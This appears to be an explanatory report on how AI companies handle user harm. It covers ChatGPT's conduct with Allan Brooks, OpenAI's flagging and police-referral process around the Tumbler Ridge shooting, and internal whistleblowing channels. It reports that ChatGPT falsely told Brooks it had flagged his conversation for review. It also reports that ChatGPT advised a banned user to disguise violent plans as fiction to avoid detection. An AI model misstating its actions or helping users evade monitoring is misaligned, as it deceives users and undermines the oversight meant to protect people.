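The complaint also alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Brooks used, almost entirely with single questions, although his troubles developed over weeks. It infers this from a later OpenAI document, and notes that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. The complaint treats this list as a sign that OpenAI knew about his condition, but the argument is weak because ChatGPT could have drawn the list from his messages without anyone at the company reading them. His e-mails to support are better evidence of what OpenAI knew because a staff member answered them, although he sent them after he had begun to recover.

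OpenAI responded to Adler's findings in October 2025, before the November lawsuits. A spokesperson told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, with advice from mental health experts. The changes included directing users to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions. Raicu reports that later that month, OpenAI claimed a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations.

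The spokesperson's statement, as Nolan quotes it, does not mention the replies from support or the chatbot's false claims that it had alerted the company. A chatbot could become much better at suggesting breaks and still make such claims. Adler's recommendations address the support replies more directly. Futurism reports that he advised OpenAI to staff its support teams with experts trained to handle experiences like the one Brooks described.

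### Honesty rules and working channels

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want their models to be honest about what they can do. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, says models should be forthright about their capabilities and actions. ChatGPT's messages to Brooks plainly did not meet that standard. The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI aims for, which training does not always produce.

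Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, says Claude should be honest about what it did and didn't do. It also says Claude should always tell users what it can't help with so they can look elsewhere, even if a business using Claude instructs it not to. The second rule may be more useful to someone trying to report a problem. If the chatbot had told Brooks that it couldn't send his report, he would have known straight away that he needed another route.

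Some products, such as OpenAI's support chat, let an AI system pass a problem to a person. But ZDNET's test of OpenAI's support bot showed that users can't rely on everything such a system says about its abilities.

An AI system may also raise its own concerns without a user asking. Anthropic states in its constitution, published in January 2026, that some Claude instances (running copies of the model) inside the company can raise concerns directly about their own welfare, Anthropic's conduct or anything else. Anthropic says it documents and investigates these concerns and responds where possible.

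The constitution does not explain which instances have this channel, who reads the reports or how many there have been, so outsiders cannot judge from it whether a concern from Claude has ever changed a decision. Even if a report reached the right person, staff would still have to check it against logs and other records, since a model can misdescribe both events and its own abilities.

Claude can report a concern through a designated channel if someone with the authority to do so has explicitly authorised it, but under Anthropic's constitution it should, for now, basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. Anthropic says it does not yet consider Claude's judgement good enough, and a false accusation could do serious harm. The drawback is that if the concern is about Anthropic itself, the company controls both the channel and the investigation. Anthropic has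 said only that some instances of Claude inside the company can report concerns directly, so Claude may be unable to report a problem when a customer asks it to.

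## How flagged conversations are reviewed and when police are told

OpenAI flags conversations using software that scans them in the background. Most flags end in a dismissal or a ban, but a few lead to a law-enforcement referral, in which the company tells the police about a user without waiting for a request. ChatGPT told one user, Allan Brooks, that it had flagged his conversation for human review itself, but it had no way to do so.

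OpenAI described how it reviews flagged conversations and when it tells police in *Our commitment to community safety*, published on 28 April 2026. Eleven weeks earlier, a user whose account it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada.

### From a flag to the police

The review process starts when OpenAI's automated tools flag a conversation or account. Because a concerning conversation can include messages that seem harmless on their own, the company has also tried to make ChatGPT better at noticing risks that build up over time. OpenAI calls noticing these risks a difficult, long-term challenge in a separate post on sensitive conversations.

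A trained reviewer then reads the conversation and considers any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case on. If the reviewer finds a violation that calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Most bans for violence lead to no further action unless the user appeals.

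Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A user does not have to state a target, a weapon and a date to meet the test, because OpenAI accepts that someone may be planning an attack without discussing all three with a chatbot.

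A reviewer can be certain that a user should be banned but unsure whether to refer them to the police, because a ban depends on what the user did on the service and a referral depends on what they may do outside it. Banning the user also hinders the investigation, because the company no longer sees messages that might show whether the danger is growing.

OpenAI's post does not list the criteria, set a deadline or explain whether the user learns of a referral. It also does not identify who makes the final decision, and the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits depend largely on that point.

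Google's privacy policy allows it to share personal information when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect its users or the public from harm. Anthropic's has a similar clause about people's health and safety. These clauses permit a referral to police, but Gemini and Claude users can't tell from them what would trigger one or who would decide. OpenAI's account is more informative, though it has gaps.

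### Warnings to parents and trusted contacts

The swimmer in the invented case would probably never be considered for referral to police, because he didn't threaten anyone else. For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to show local crisis services and encourage them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, ChatGPT should direct them to emergency help.

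OpenAI may also notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It contacts them by e-mail, text message or push notification and shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe. Parents can't read the conversations. Since July 2026, linked parents also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

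In its April post, OpenAI promised adults a similar feature that would soon let them name a trusted contact for the company to notify when they may need support. If the swimmer had named his sister, she might have phoned him before he set out. Notifying her would be a much milder intervention than a police visit, and OpenAI could justify it on weaker evidence.

Both kinds of notice work only if someone has set them up in advance. If a teenager opens a second account and does not link it, parents get no alerts about it. Linking the accounts does not seem to guarantee a timely warning either, since Common Sense Media found that alerts often came late or not at all.

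### What happened at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some saw the scenarios as a possible sign of real violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to.

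OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later told the newspaper that the activity had not met the criteria for a referral, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has systems to stop banned users from returning, but it discovered this account only after the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) had named her as the shooter, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had advised her there on how to avoid another flag, by presenting violent scenarios as fiction and leaving out real places. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* repeats that report. If the report is accurate, ChatGPT helped a banned user get past OpenAI's monitoring.

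On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the RCMP after it learned of the shooting. Later that month, Canadian ministers summoned its representatives to Ottawa. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI disclosed the second account and announced changes. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, wrote that the company "would refer" the account to the police if it found it today, as quoted in *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account*.

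In April, Altman wrote in a letter to the local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

The word "imminent" may explain much of the June decision. The attack came eight months later, so even a reviewer who recognized that Van Rootselaar was dangerous could have concluded that she was not about to act. If so, the rule was more at fault than the people who applied it. But OpenAI still used the phrase "imminent and credible" in April 2026, two months after O'Leary had written that the same account would now qualify. The company must be interpreting the phrase more loosely than before, and outsiders can't see by how much.

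No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The Wall Street Journal reported that local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. One more report might have changed little, but the police could have read the messages alongside what they knew about the guns, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do. This is a good reason for a company to refer some cases that look doubtful based on the chat alone.

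### Who made the decision

OpenAI has confirmed the outline of these events: its system flagged the account, the company considered telling the police but banned the user without doing so, and it missed the second account. The Wall Street Journal first reported the sequence, and Mother Jones (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that April.

The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. The complaints filed in September 2026 allege that the company's global affairs team then overruled the investigators. That team handles public relations and public policy under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision and that Altman ratified it.

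OpenAI denies this. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said in a statement quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that investigators reported to him in any way. Kwon said he oversees both the legal department and Intelligence and Investigations. He also denied that political or public relations factors played a part.

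Neither side has proved its version in public. The plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they believe something is true but lack direct knowledge. In the statement NPR quotes, Kwon firmly denies Lehane's role but does not address whether investigators recommended a referral or who turned them down. His account of the reporting lines leaves open the possibility that someone in his part of the company turned them down. The Wall Street Journal's report that leaders made the decision against the wishes of some staff fits either version.

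This distinction matters for the process as well as for the lawsuits. If an executive responsible for investigations judged the evidence too weak, the problem was OpenAI's threshold for referring cases to the police. If a public relations team blocked the referral, the escalation route failed, and better criteria alone would not fix it.

### The lawsuits and the first rulings

The families of seven people who were killed or injured sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. Eby later claimed that OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). In early September, 30 more people who were at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed complaints in a federal court in San Francisco.

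British Columbia sued OpenAI later that month, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province wants OpenAI to release the chat logs and to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental health services, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

OpenAI responded in September with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also asked for the case to be tried in British Columbia. The province wants to keep the case in California because the logs and OpenAI's internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

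In November, OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 suits then pending. On referrals, they mainly argue that they had no legal duty to warn anyone. One plaintiff, the husband of a victim, had relied on psychotherapists' duty under California law to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (Infobae, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*, 2026; Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

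OpenAI's position is only partly like a therapist's. A therapist knows the patient and accepts a professional responsibility for them, and OpenAI has no such relationship with its hundreds of millions of users. But when its employees debated a referral, they were reading one person's messages and judging how dangerous she was, which is close to what the law requires of a therapist. Altman's apology does not settle whether OpenAI had a similar legal duty, since a company can regret a decision that the law allowed.

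OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, and that the law on defective products doesn't apply to ChatGPT because it is an online service. These arguments mainly concern what ChatGPT wrote to Van Rootselaar, rather than whether the company should have called the police.

The company's lawyers add that she sent an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 and about three a day from November, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The drop came months after the June decision, so it cannot justify that decision. The lack of any mention of the school is also weak evidence about whether a referral was warranted, because OpenAI's published criteria do not require a named target. Both facts may still help the company argue that it could not have foreseen this particular attack.

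On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the chat material secret. OpenAI had argued for secrecy by citing the RCMP's investigation, privacy considerations in British Columbia and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that limits when communications providers may disclose users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, Global News reported. No Canadian authority had formally asked her to seal the documents, and the province opposed secrecy.

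She allowed OpenAI to black out instructions for making explosives or other weapons and one person's name. The other passages in the complaints were to become public on 8 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The parties still have to negotiate cuts to the annex that holds the full logs, which the province and the school district put at more than 29,000 messages. (OpenAI's lower count may leave out ChatGPT's replies.)

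The logs will let outsiders judge how alarming the June conversations were, but only the internal review records would show who overruled whom. The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. Corley scheduled a hearing for 17 December on the request to move the case to Canada.

OpenAI is also resisting disclosure in British Columbia. It has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the privacy commissioner's September order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, including whether those answers could influence behaviour.

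### Why a lower threshold is costly

A hypothetical example shows why a company can't simply report everyone its software flags. The numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not measurements of OpenAI's performance.

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in 10 million, or 120 people, is planning violence. A classifier that flags all 120 and wrongly flags just 0.01% of the other users would flag about 120,000 people by mistake, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

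About ten full-time reviewers could read 120,000 flags in a year, at ten minutes each, or 20,000 hours in total. Deciding which users to report to the police is harder, because a novelist can write something that looks like a plan, while a person with a real plan may reveal little. Reviewers have to choose how much evidence to require. The table is based on assumed reporting rates for three thresholds: a high one leads reviewers to report half of the real planners and 0.2% of the wrongly flagged users, a middle one 80% and 2%, and a low one 95% and 10%.

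| Threshold | Planners reported | Planners missed | Other people wrongly reported | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 60 | 240 | 1 in 5 |
| Middle | 96 | 24 | 2,400 | 1 in 26 |
| Low | 114 | 6 | 12,000 | 1 in 106 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 36 more planners and wrongly reports 2,160 more people, or 60 for each extra planner. The next step down catches only 18 more and wrongly reports about 533 people for each. At that threshold, the police would also have to find the 114 real cases among more than 12,000 reports, and they might start to disregard the company's referrals.

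The right threshold depends partly on what the police do with a report. Sixty mistaken reports may be acceptable to stop one attack if an officer phones the person and checks whether they own a gun, but they may not be if armed officers break down the door. The example also overstates how well the software detects threats. Someone who disguises a plan as fiction may never trigger a flag, and no referral threshold will catch that person.

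Base rates are a poor defence of the June 2025 decision, though. The one-in-1,000 odds apply to a raw flag. Automated detection had already flagged Van Rootselaar's account, people had reviewed it, and some of those who discussed it wanted to call the police. The odds that such a case is real must be much higher, although no outsider has the figures.

### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's most important change is the looser reading of its referral criteria. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026) reports the company's claim that it would have told police about the messages under the new approach. OpenAI also says it has improved its detection of people who return after a ban, and it has set up a direct contact channel with police, according to the German broadcaster DW. A direct channel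 should save time once staff have decided to refer a case, but the Tumbler Ridge case stopped before that point in June 2025.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. It also did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from. The total alone therefore does not show how far the threshold for referral has moved, or whether the referrals reflected good judgement or were largely false alarms.

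For comparison, OpenAI lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the whole first half of 2026. The periods differ, but OpenAI now appears to contact the police about possible violence far more often than it receives emergency requests.

OpenAI claims that the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One concerns a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer whom the authorities accuse of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

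This case suggests that a referral can work across borders, but it can't be one of the third-quarter referrals. The farmer left custody on 13 August, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the quarter began. The lawyer's objection also deserves an answer, because an investigator who reads only the user's half of a conversation can't see whether the chatbot suggested or encouraged the worst parts. The second report concerns a cyberstalking case in Florida.

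The October announcement also added steps short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and restrict practical information about weapons for teenagers, who can still ask how to prevent or de-escalate violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. A pause gives staff an option between doing nothing and banning the user, but it may also lead a dangerous user to take more care to avoid detection.

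OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report will explain how the company detects and investigates violence and will include anonymised examples. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. The most useful additions would be the number of cases investigators recommended for referral and how many of those someone above them rejected, which would show how often disputes like the one in June 2025 occur.

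### The privacy objection

In September 2026, two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action accusing the company of misleading people about how private their conversations are. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

People tell chatbots things they may not have told anyone else. If they fear that a stranger will read a confession of violent thoughts, some will stop confiding in ChatGPT or switch to a service that nobody monitors. This would harm people who were never dangerous and might have accepted a suggestion to seek help. A mistaken referral does more direct harm, particularly when police arrive at the home of someone in a mental health crisis.

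OpenAI has responded to such worries by saying that reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. In its April post, it calls them "trained personnel", which could include contractors, so the allegation about outside companies remains unanswered. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that when it decides whether to refer a user to police, it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause. This was its reasoning for a high threshold in the Van Rootselaar case.

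A high threshold for calling the police protects people from mistaken visits, but it does little for the privacy of their chats. In the illustrative example, reviewers read about 120,000 innocent users' conversations whichever row of the table the company chooses. To reduce that number, the company would have to build a more accurate classifier or accept that its software will miss more real cases. Privacy is therefore a better argument for careful flagging than for refusing to call the police once several employees have read the messages and are worried.

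### Who should set the threshold

OpenAI currently sets its own threshold and can change it without asking anyone. Tim Marple, who worked on its investigations team in 2024, objects that only people who make money from the safety systems examine them. He told NPR that governments should require companies to report violent threats. In February, Eby called for a single Canadian standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes urge Canada to bring consumer chatbots under a planned law on online harm.

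US law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. Staff can usually recognise an illegal image, but a violent plan is harder to identify because a killer, a crime writer and an angry teenager can all write the same words.

A reporting law would also have to avoid making companies too cautious. If it penalized them for every attack they missed but not for mistaken reports, their safest course would be to refer almost everyone, as in the bottom row of the table. It could reduce that incentive by protecting companies that make reasonable decisions in good faith and requiring them to record who made each decision and why. Such a record would have answered the main factual question in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits.

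## How employees raise safety concerns inside the company

In June 2025, several OpenAI employees wanted the company to alert Canadian police about Jesse Van Rootselaar, but its leaders decided against it. The company's rules on raising concerns would not have helped those employees much. Its policy at the time was to investigate reports of misconduct but refer concerns about business or policy decisions to the teams responsible for them (OpenAI, 2024). An employee who thought the leaders had misjudged a threat was not accusing anyone of misconduct, so the concern would probably have gone back to the people who had made the decision.

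OpenAI replaced that policy in January 2026, a month after Anthropic published its first. Staff at both companies can now challenge a safety decision without going through their manager. OpenAI's reviewers check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, while Anthropic's check whether anyone broke the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

### How OpenAI handles a misconduct report

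OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), published on 12 January, has separate procedures for misconduct and AI safety concerns. The misconduct procedure is much more detailed.

An employee can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, the legal department, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, which takes spoken and written reports. Staff in some countries can also go to a grievance committee. Managers must promptly escalate the reports they receive. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred, so protection covers honest mistakes but not knowingly false reports.

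If the engineer in the reservoir case reports the colleague who switched off a safeguard, OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. Staff check for conflicts of interest before assigning it to an investigation team. She receives an update within 30 days of her report unless there are extenuating circumstances. OpenAI also tells her when it has resolved the case and shares as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow.

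OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, but it sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and promises no further updates before the investigation closes. It also warns that it may be unable to pursue a vague report. This is a particular risk for people who report anonymously, because investigators can ask them questions only through the Integrity Line, and they will see those questions only if they log in again.

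After some cases, including those about harassment or retaliation, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days later to ask whether anyone has retaliated. It defines retaliation broadly, including dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone who spoke up. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". It needs some exclusion like this because filing a report should not protect anyone from criticism of their work. But if the engineer gets a poor review two months after her report, her manager can call it honest feedback, and she may find it very hard to prove otherwise.

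### What OpenAI's safety review decides

Suppose an OpenAI engineer believes that the chatbot's warmer manner encourages people to do dangerous things. OpenAI would prefer her to raise this in the ordinary course of research, product development and launch meetings. It calls evaluating such concerns "a high context endeavor", meaning that people need to know a lot about the system to judge them. She can still go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, even if no meeting has rejected her concern.

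Compliance and the experts it consults can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), unless they find that the right people are already dealing with it. The engineer cannot choose which of these receives the concern or require that any of them does.

| | Misconduct report | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What reviewers ask | Did anyone break a law or policy? | Are the right people deciding, with enough information? |
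| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days (a target) | No deadline |
| First update | Within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | No deadline |
| Possible result | A finding, and perhaps discipline | No further escalation, or referral to leadership, the SAG or the SSC |
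| What the reporter hears | That the case is resolved, and the outcome where possible | That the review has ended, and the outcome "to the extent appropriate" |

OpenAI does not treat the safety review as a formal investigation, so it does not promise to appoint an investigator, collect documents, interview anyone or make a finding. If a manager recalls that the launch committee saw users' complaints about dangerous advice, and an engineer is sure it didn't, nobody has to check what the committee received.

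The deadlines also appear only in the misconduct procedure. AIWI, the whistleblower support group, counts them among the new policy's main improvements but does not mention that they don't cover safety concerns. If an engineer objects to a release planned for next week, Compliance therefore has no deadline even to confirm that it has read her message. The policy still protects her from retaliation, as long as she reasonably believes that the concern needs more attention.

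OpenAI says it keeps this channel informal because the channel exists to help it make the best safety decisions, by giving staff another way to offer "input and consideration". It adds that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so some employees will be dissatisfied with the result. It says staff who lose an argument should ask whether the decision was well intentioned, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If it was, according to OpenAI, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

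There are good reasons to keep technical disagreements out of formal investigations. Investigators are skilled at finding out who did what, but that doesn't settle how encouraging a chatbot should be. If every technical disagreement became a case against somebody, engineers would hesitate to raise one and managers would become defensive. But OpenAI could still acknowledge a safety concern within two days, write down the reasons for its answer and check that no reviewer had helped make the decision in question, all without accusing anyone or opening a formal investigation.

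The test helps some employees more than others. If the engineer found 40 complaints like the swimmer's and the launch committee saw none, she has a strong case, because she only has to show that the committee lacked information. If the committee read all 40 and kept the chatbot as it was, Compliance can close the matter even if she is right about the danger.

The test would have suited the Van Rootselaar dispute better than the old policy did. The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about whether a public relations team overruled the investigators. To check whether the right people made the decision, a reviewer would have had to find out who made it, though this might not have changed the decision.

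### Anonymity and its limits

People who use the Integrity Line can stay anonymous while they exchange messages with Compliance, and OpenAI says it cannot use the line's metadata to identify them. But the line offers little protection if a report's contents suggest who wrote it, as when it describes a test result that only four people saw.

OpenAI's 2024 policy prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 policy does not repeat this ban, although unmasking someone to punish them would still be retaliation. Staff in the European Union have stronger protection, because OpenAI promises that only authorised personnel will learn who made a report unless that person explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. EU staff can also ask to meet Compliance in person, and the policy's protections in the EU cover former employees, job applicants,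 suppliers and people who help someone report.

OpenAI allows staff to go to a government authority without telling the company first, but its policy lists unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reports that the company has since dismissed three safety researchers whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The article quotes OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

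### How Anthropic handles a report that it broke its safety policy

Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns. The first is an emergency alert system for incidents in which someone may be using Anthropic's services to cause harm. The second is a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The third is for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), anonymously if staff wish. Only the third has a detailed published procedure. According to Anthropic's RSP update log, the company first published that procedure in December 2025, revised it internally in February 2026 and posted the new version on 24 March.

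The February revision added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. These questions do not count as reports. This is sensible for small doubts, since the RSP is long and has changed several times in 2026, and an employee may only need someone to explain that a rule has changed. But a serious problem could end with a reassuring conversation and no record. An employee who is not satisfied with the answer should file a formal report, because Anthropic's promises to investigate and inform the board apply to reports.

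Anthropic employees can report concerns formally by e-mail or through an anonymous hotline on NAVEX, an outside platform, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). They can reach the platform from a personal device and log in again later to read and answer questions. AIWI noted that the policy seems open to research partners and organisations that test Anthropic's models, but found its exact coverage of them unclear.

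At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives and investigates reports by default. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, held the role when AIWI wrote. The officer also approves decisions about developing and releasing models, so a report that the company released a model without a required test could go to the person who approved the release.

In December 2025, reports about the conduct of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) went to the company's president, according to AIWI. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, requires the recipients of such reports to include at least one board member. It also requires that staff have a choice of recipients for any report, including an executive who does not report to the RSO.

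The choice of recipient matters. An engineer who discovers that a team skipped a test may not know that the RSO agreed to it. She would think her report was about the team and send it to the RSO, and the rule that brings in a director might not apply until somebody realised that the RSO had made the decision. Sending the report to the other executive avoids this problem.

Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and document both the report and its findings. It does not define "promptly" in days. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, confirmed or not. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly, and it may tell the public.

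Suppose staff file three reports in one quarter. The first is mistaken, the second concerns a test finished three days late without creating any danger, and the third concerns a model released without a required safeguard. The board hears about all three in the quarterly update, but only the third requires prompt notice. Since the RSO is the default investigator, he may also judge whether a risk is material. If he wrongly dismisses the third report, the directors might not hear of it until the quarterly update, up to three months later. If the update covered only confirmed breaches, the directors would not learn of wrongly dismissed reports, which most need a second look.

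### Where the two companies' policies differ

Anthropic promises an investigation, a written record and regular updates to the board, while OpenAI promises none of these for a safety concern. But OpenAI accepts a much wider range of concerns. The engineer could report her worry about the reservoir swim to its Integrity Line. At Anthropic, her worry would not involve a breach of the RSP, which covers catastrophic risks, so she would have to use the general forum or another internal policy. AIWI reported in December 2025 that Anthropic had other policies for violations of law and misconduct unrelated to the RSP, but had not published them.

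A channel for reporting broken commitments also covers only what the company has committed to. Anthropic now sets many of its safety aims in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of "ambitious but achievable goals" that it may change. It promises to report when it misses a goal, but a miss is not clearly a breach of the policy. An employee who believes the RSP itself permits too much risk has no breach to report through this channel, while at OpenAI she could at least submit the concern and ask for it to go to the SSC.

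Anthropic shares unredacted versions of its Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. Those employees can compare the internal versions with the public ones, and under the RSP, Anthropic expects them to raise concerns if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic also plans to have an outside party check about once a year whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the board received its quarterly updates, but will not examine whether an investigator reached the right conclusion.

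### What other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from advanced technology, surveyed AI companies about their internal channels before OpenAI and Anthropic issued their current policies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the most favourable answer on independence, which was that the staff who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. These answers are self-reported, and AIWI's doubts about the independence of OpenAI's Compliance team are one reason to be cautious about them. The same top answer from four very different companies is also weak evidence without supporting documents.

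Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that its whistleblowing policy was public, pointing to Google's Code of Conduct, and added that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. In its review of what companies publish, FLI nonetheless recorded that Google DeepMind has no public-facing whistleblowing policy, although the code names channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation against employees and the extended workforce.

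In the survey, Google DeepMind claimed the strictest deadlines of any company: acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30 and a final outcome within 90. It said that if it missed them, people who had raised concerns could escalate both internally and to regulators. These terms would be better than OpenAI's, but because this part of the rules is unpublished, nobody outside Google can check whether it contains those deadlines or whether they apply to concerns about conduct that breaks no rule.

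Meta's Code of Conduct mentions a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that FLI could not find publicly. The code describes reporting channels and the investigation process and bans retaliation, and Meta links to its integrity hotline. FLI published no survey answers from Meta, so less is known about Meta's procedure than about Google's.

xAI has a private policy, and by its own account it is narrow. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, xAI said that the policy covers violations of laws and regulations but did not select breaches of its safety framework, other credible safety concerns or pressure to lower safety standards. Staff can report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or an authority. The policy allows anonymous reports without specifying how the company protects the reporter's identity, and sets no deadlines. An xAI engineer with a worry like the reservoir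 case would therefore have no clear place to take it, since a chatbot can encourage a dangerous swim without breaking any law.

FLI found no published policy at DeepSeek or Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Alibaba's Code of Ethics directs staff to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. FLI's index and AIWI's ratings do not cover Microsoft, so they provide no evidence about the quality of its channels.

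### How outsiders rate the channels

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies on a long list of features, with up to ten points for each. The table shows the averages from FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The last column shows grades from FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, which covered nine companies. Each grade combines four indicators of governance and accountability, so it reflects more than the quality of a company's reporting channels.

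| Company | Policy for staff concerns | Policy score, November 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published | 4.8 | C |
| Anthropic | Published for RSP breaches, otherwise unpublished | 4.7 | B |
| Google DeepMind | Code of conduct published, detailed policies unpublished | 4.9 | C- |
| Meta | Code of conduct published, detailed policy unpublished | 2.2 | D+ |
| xAI | Unpublished | 1.0 | F |

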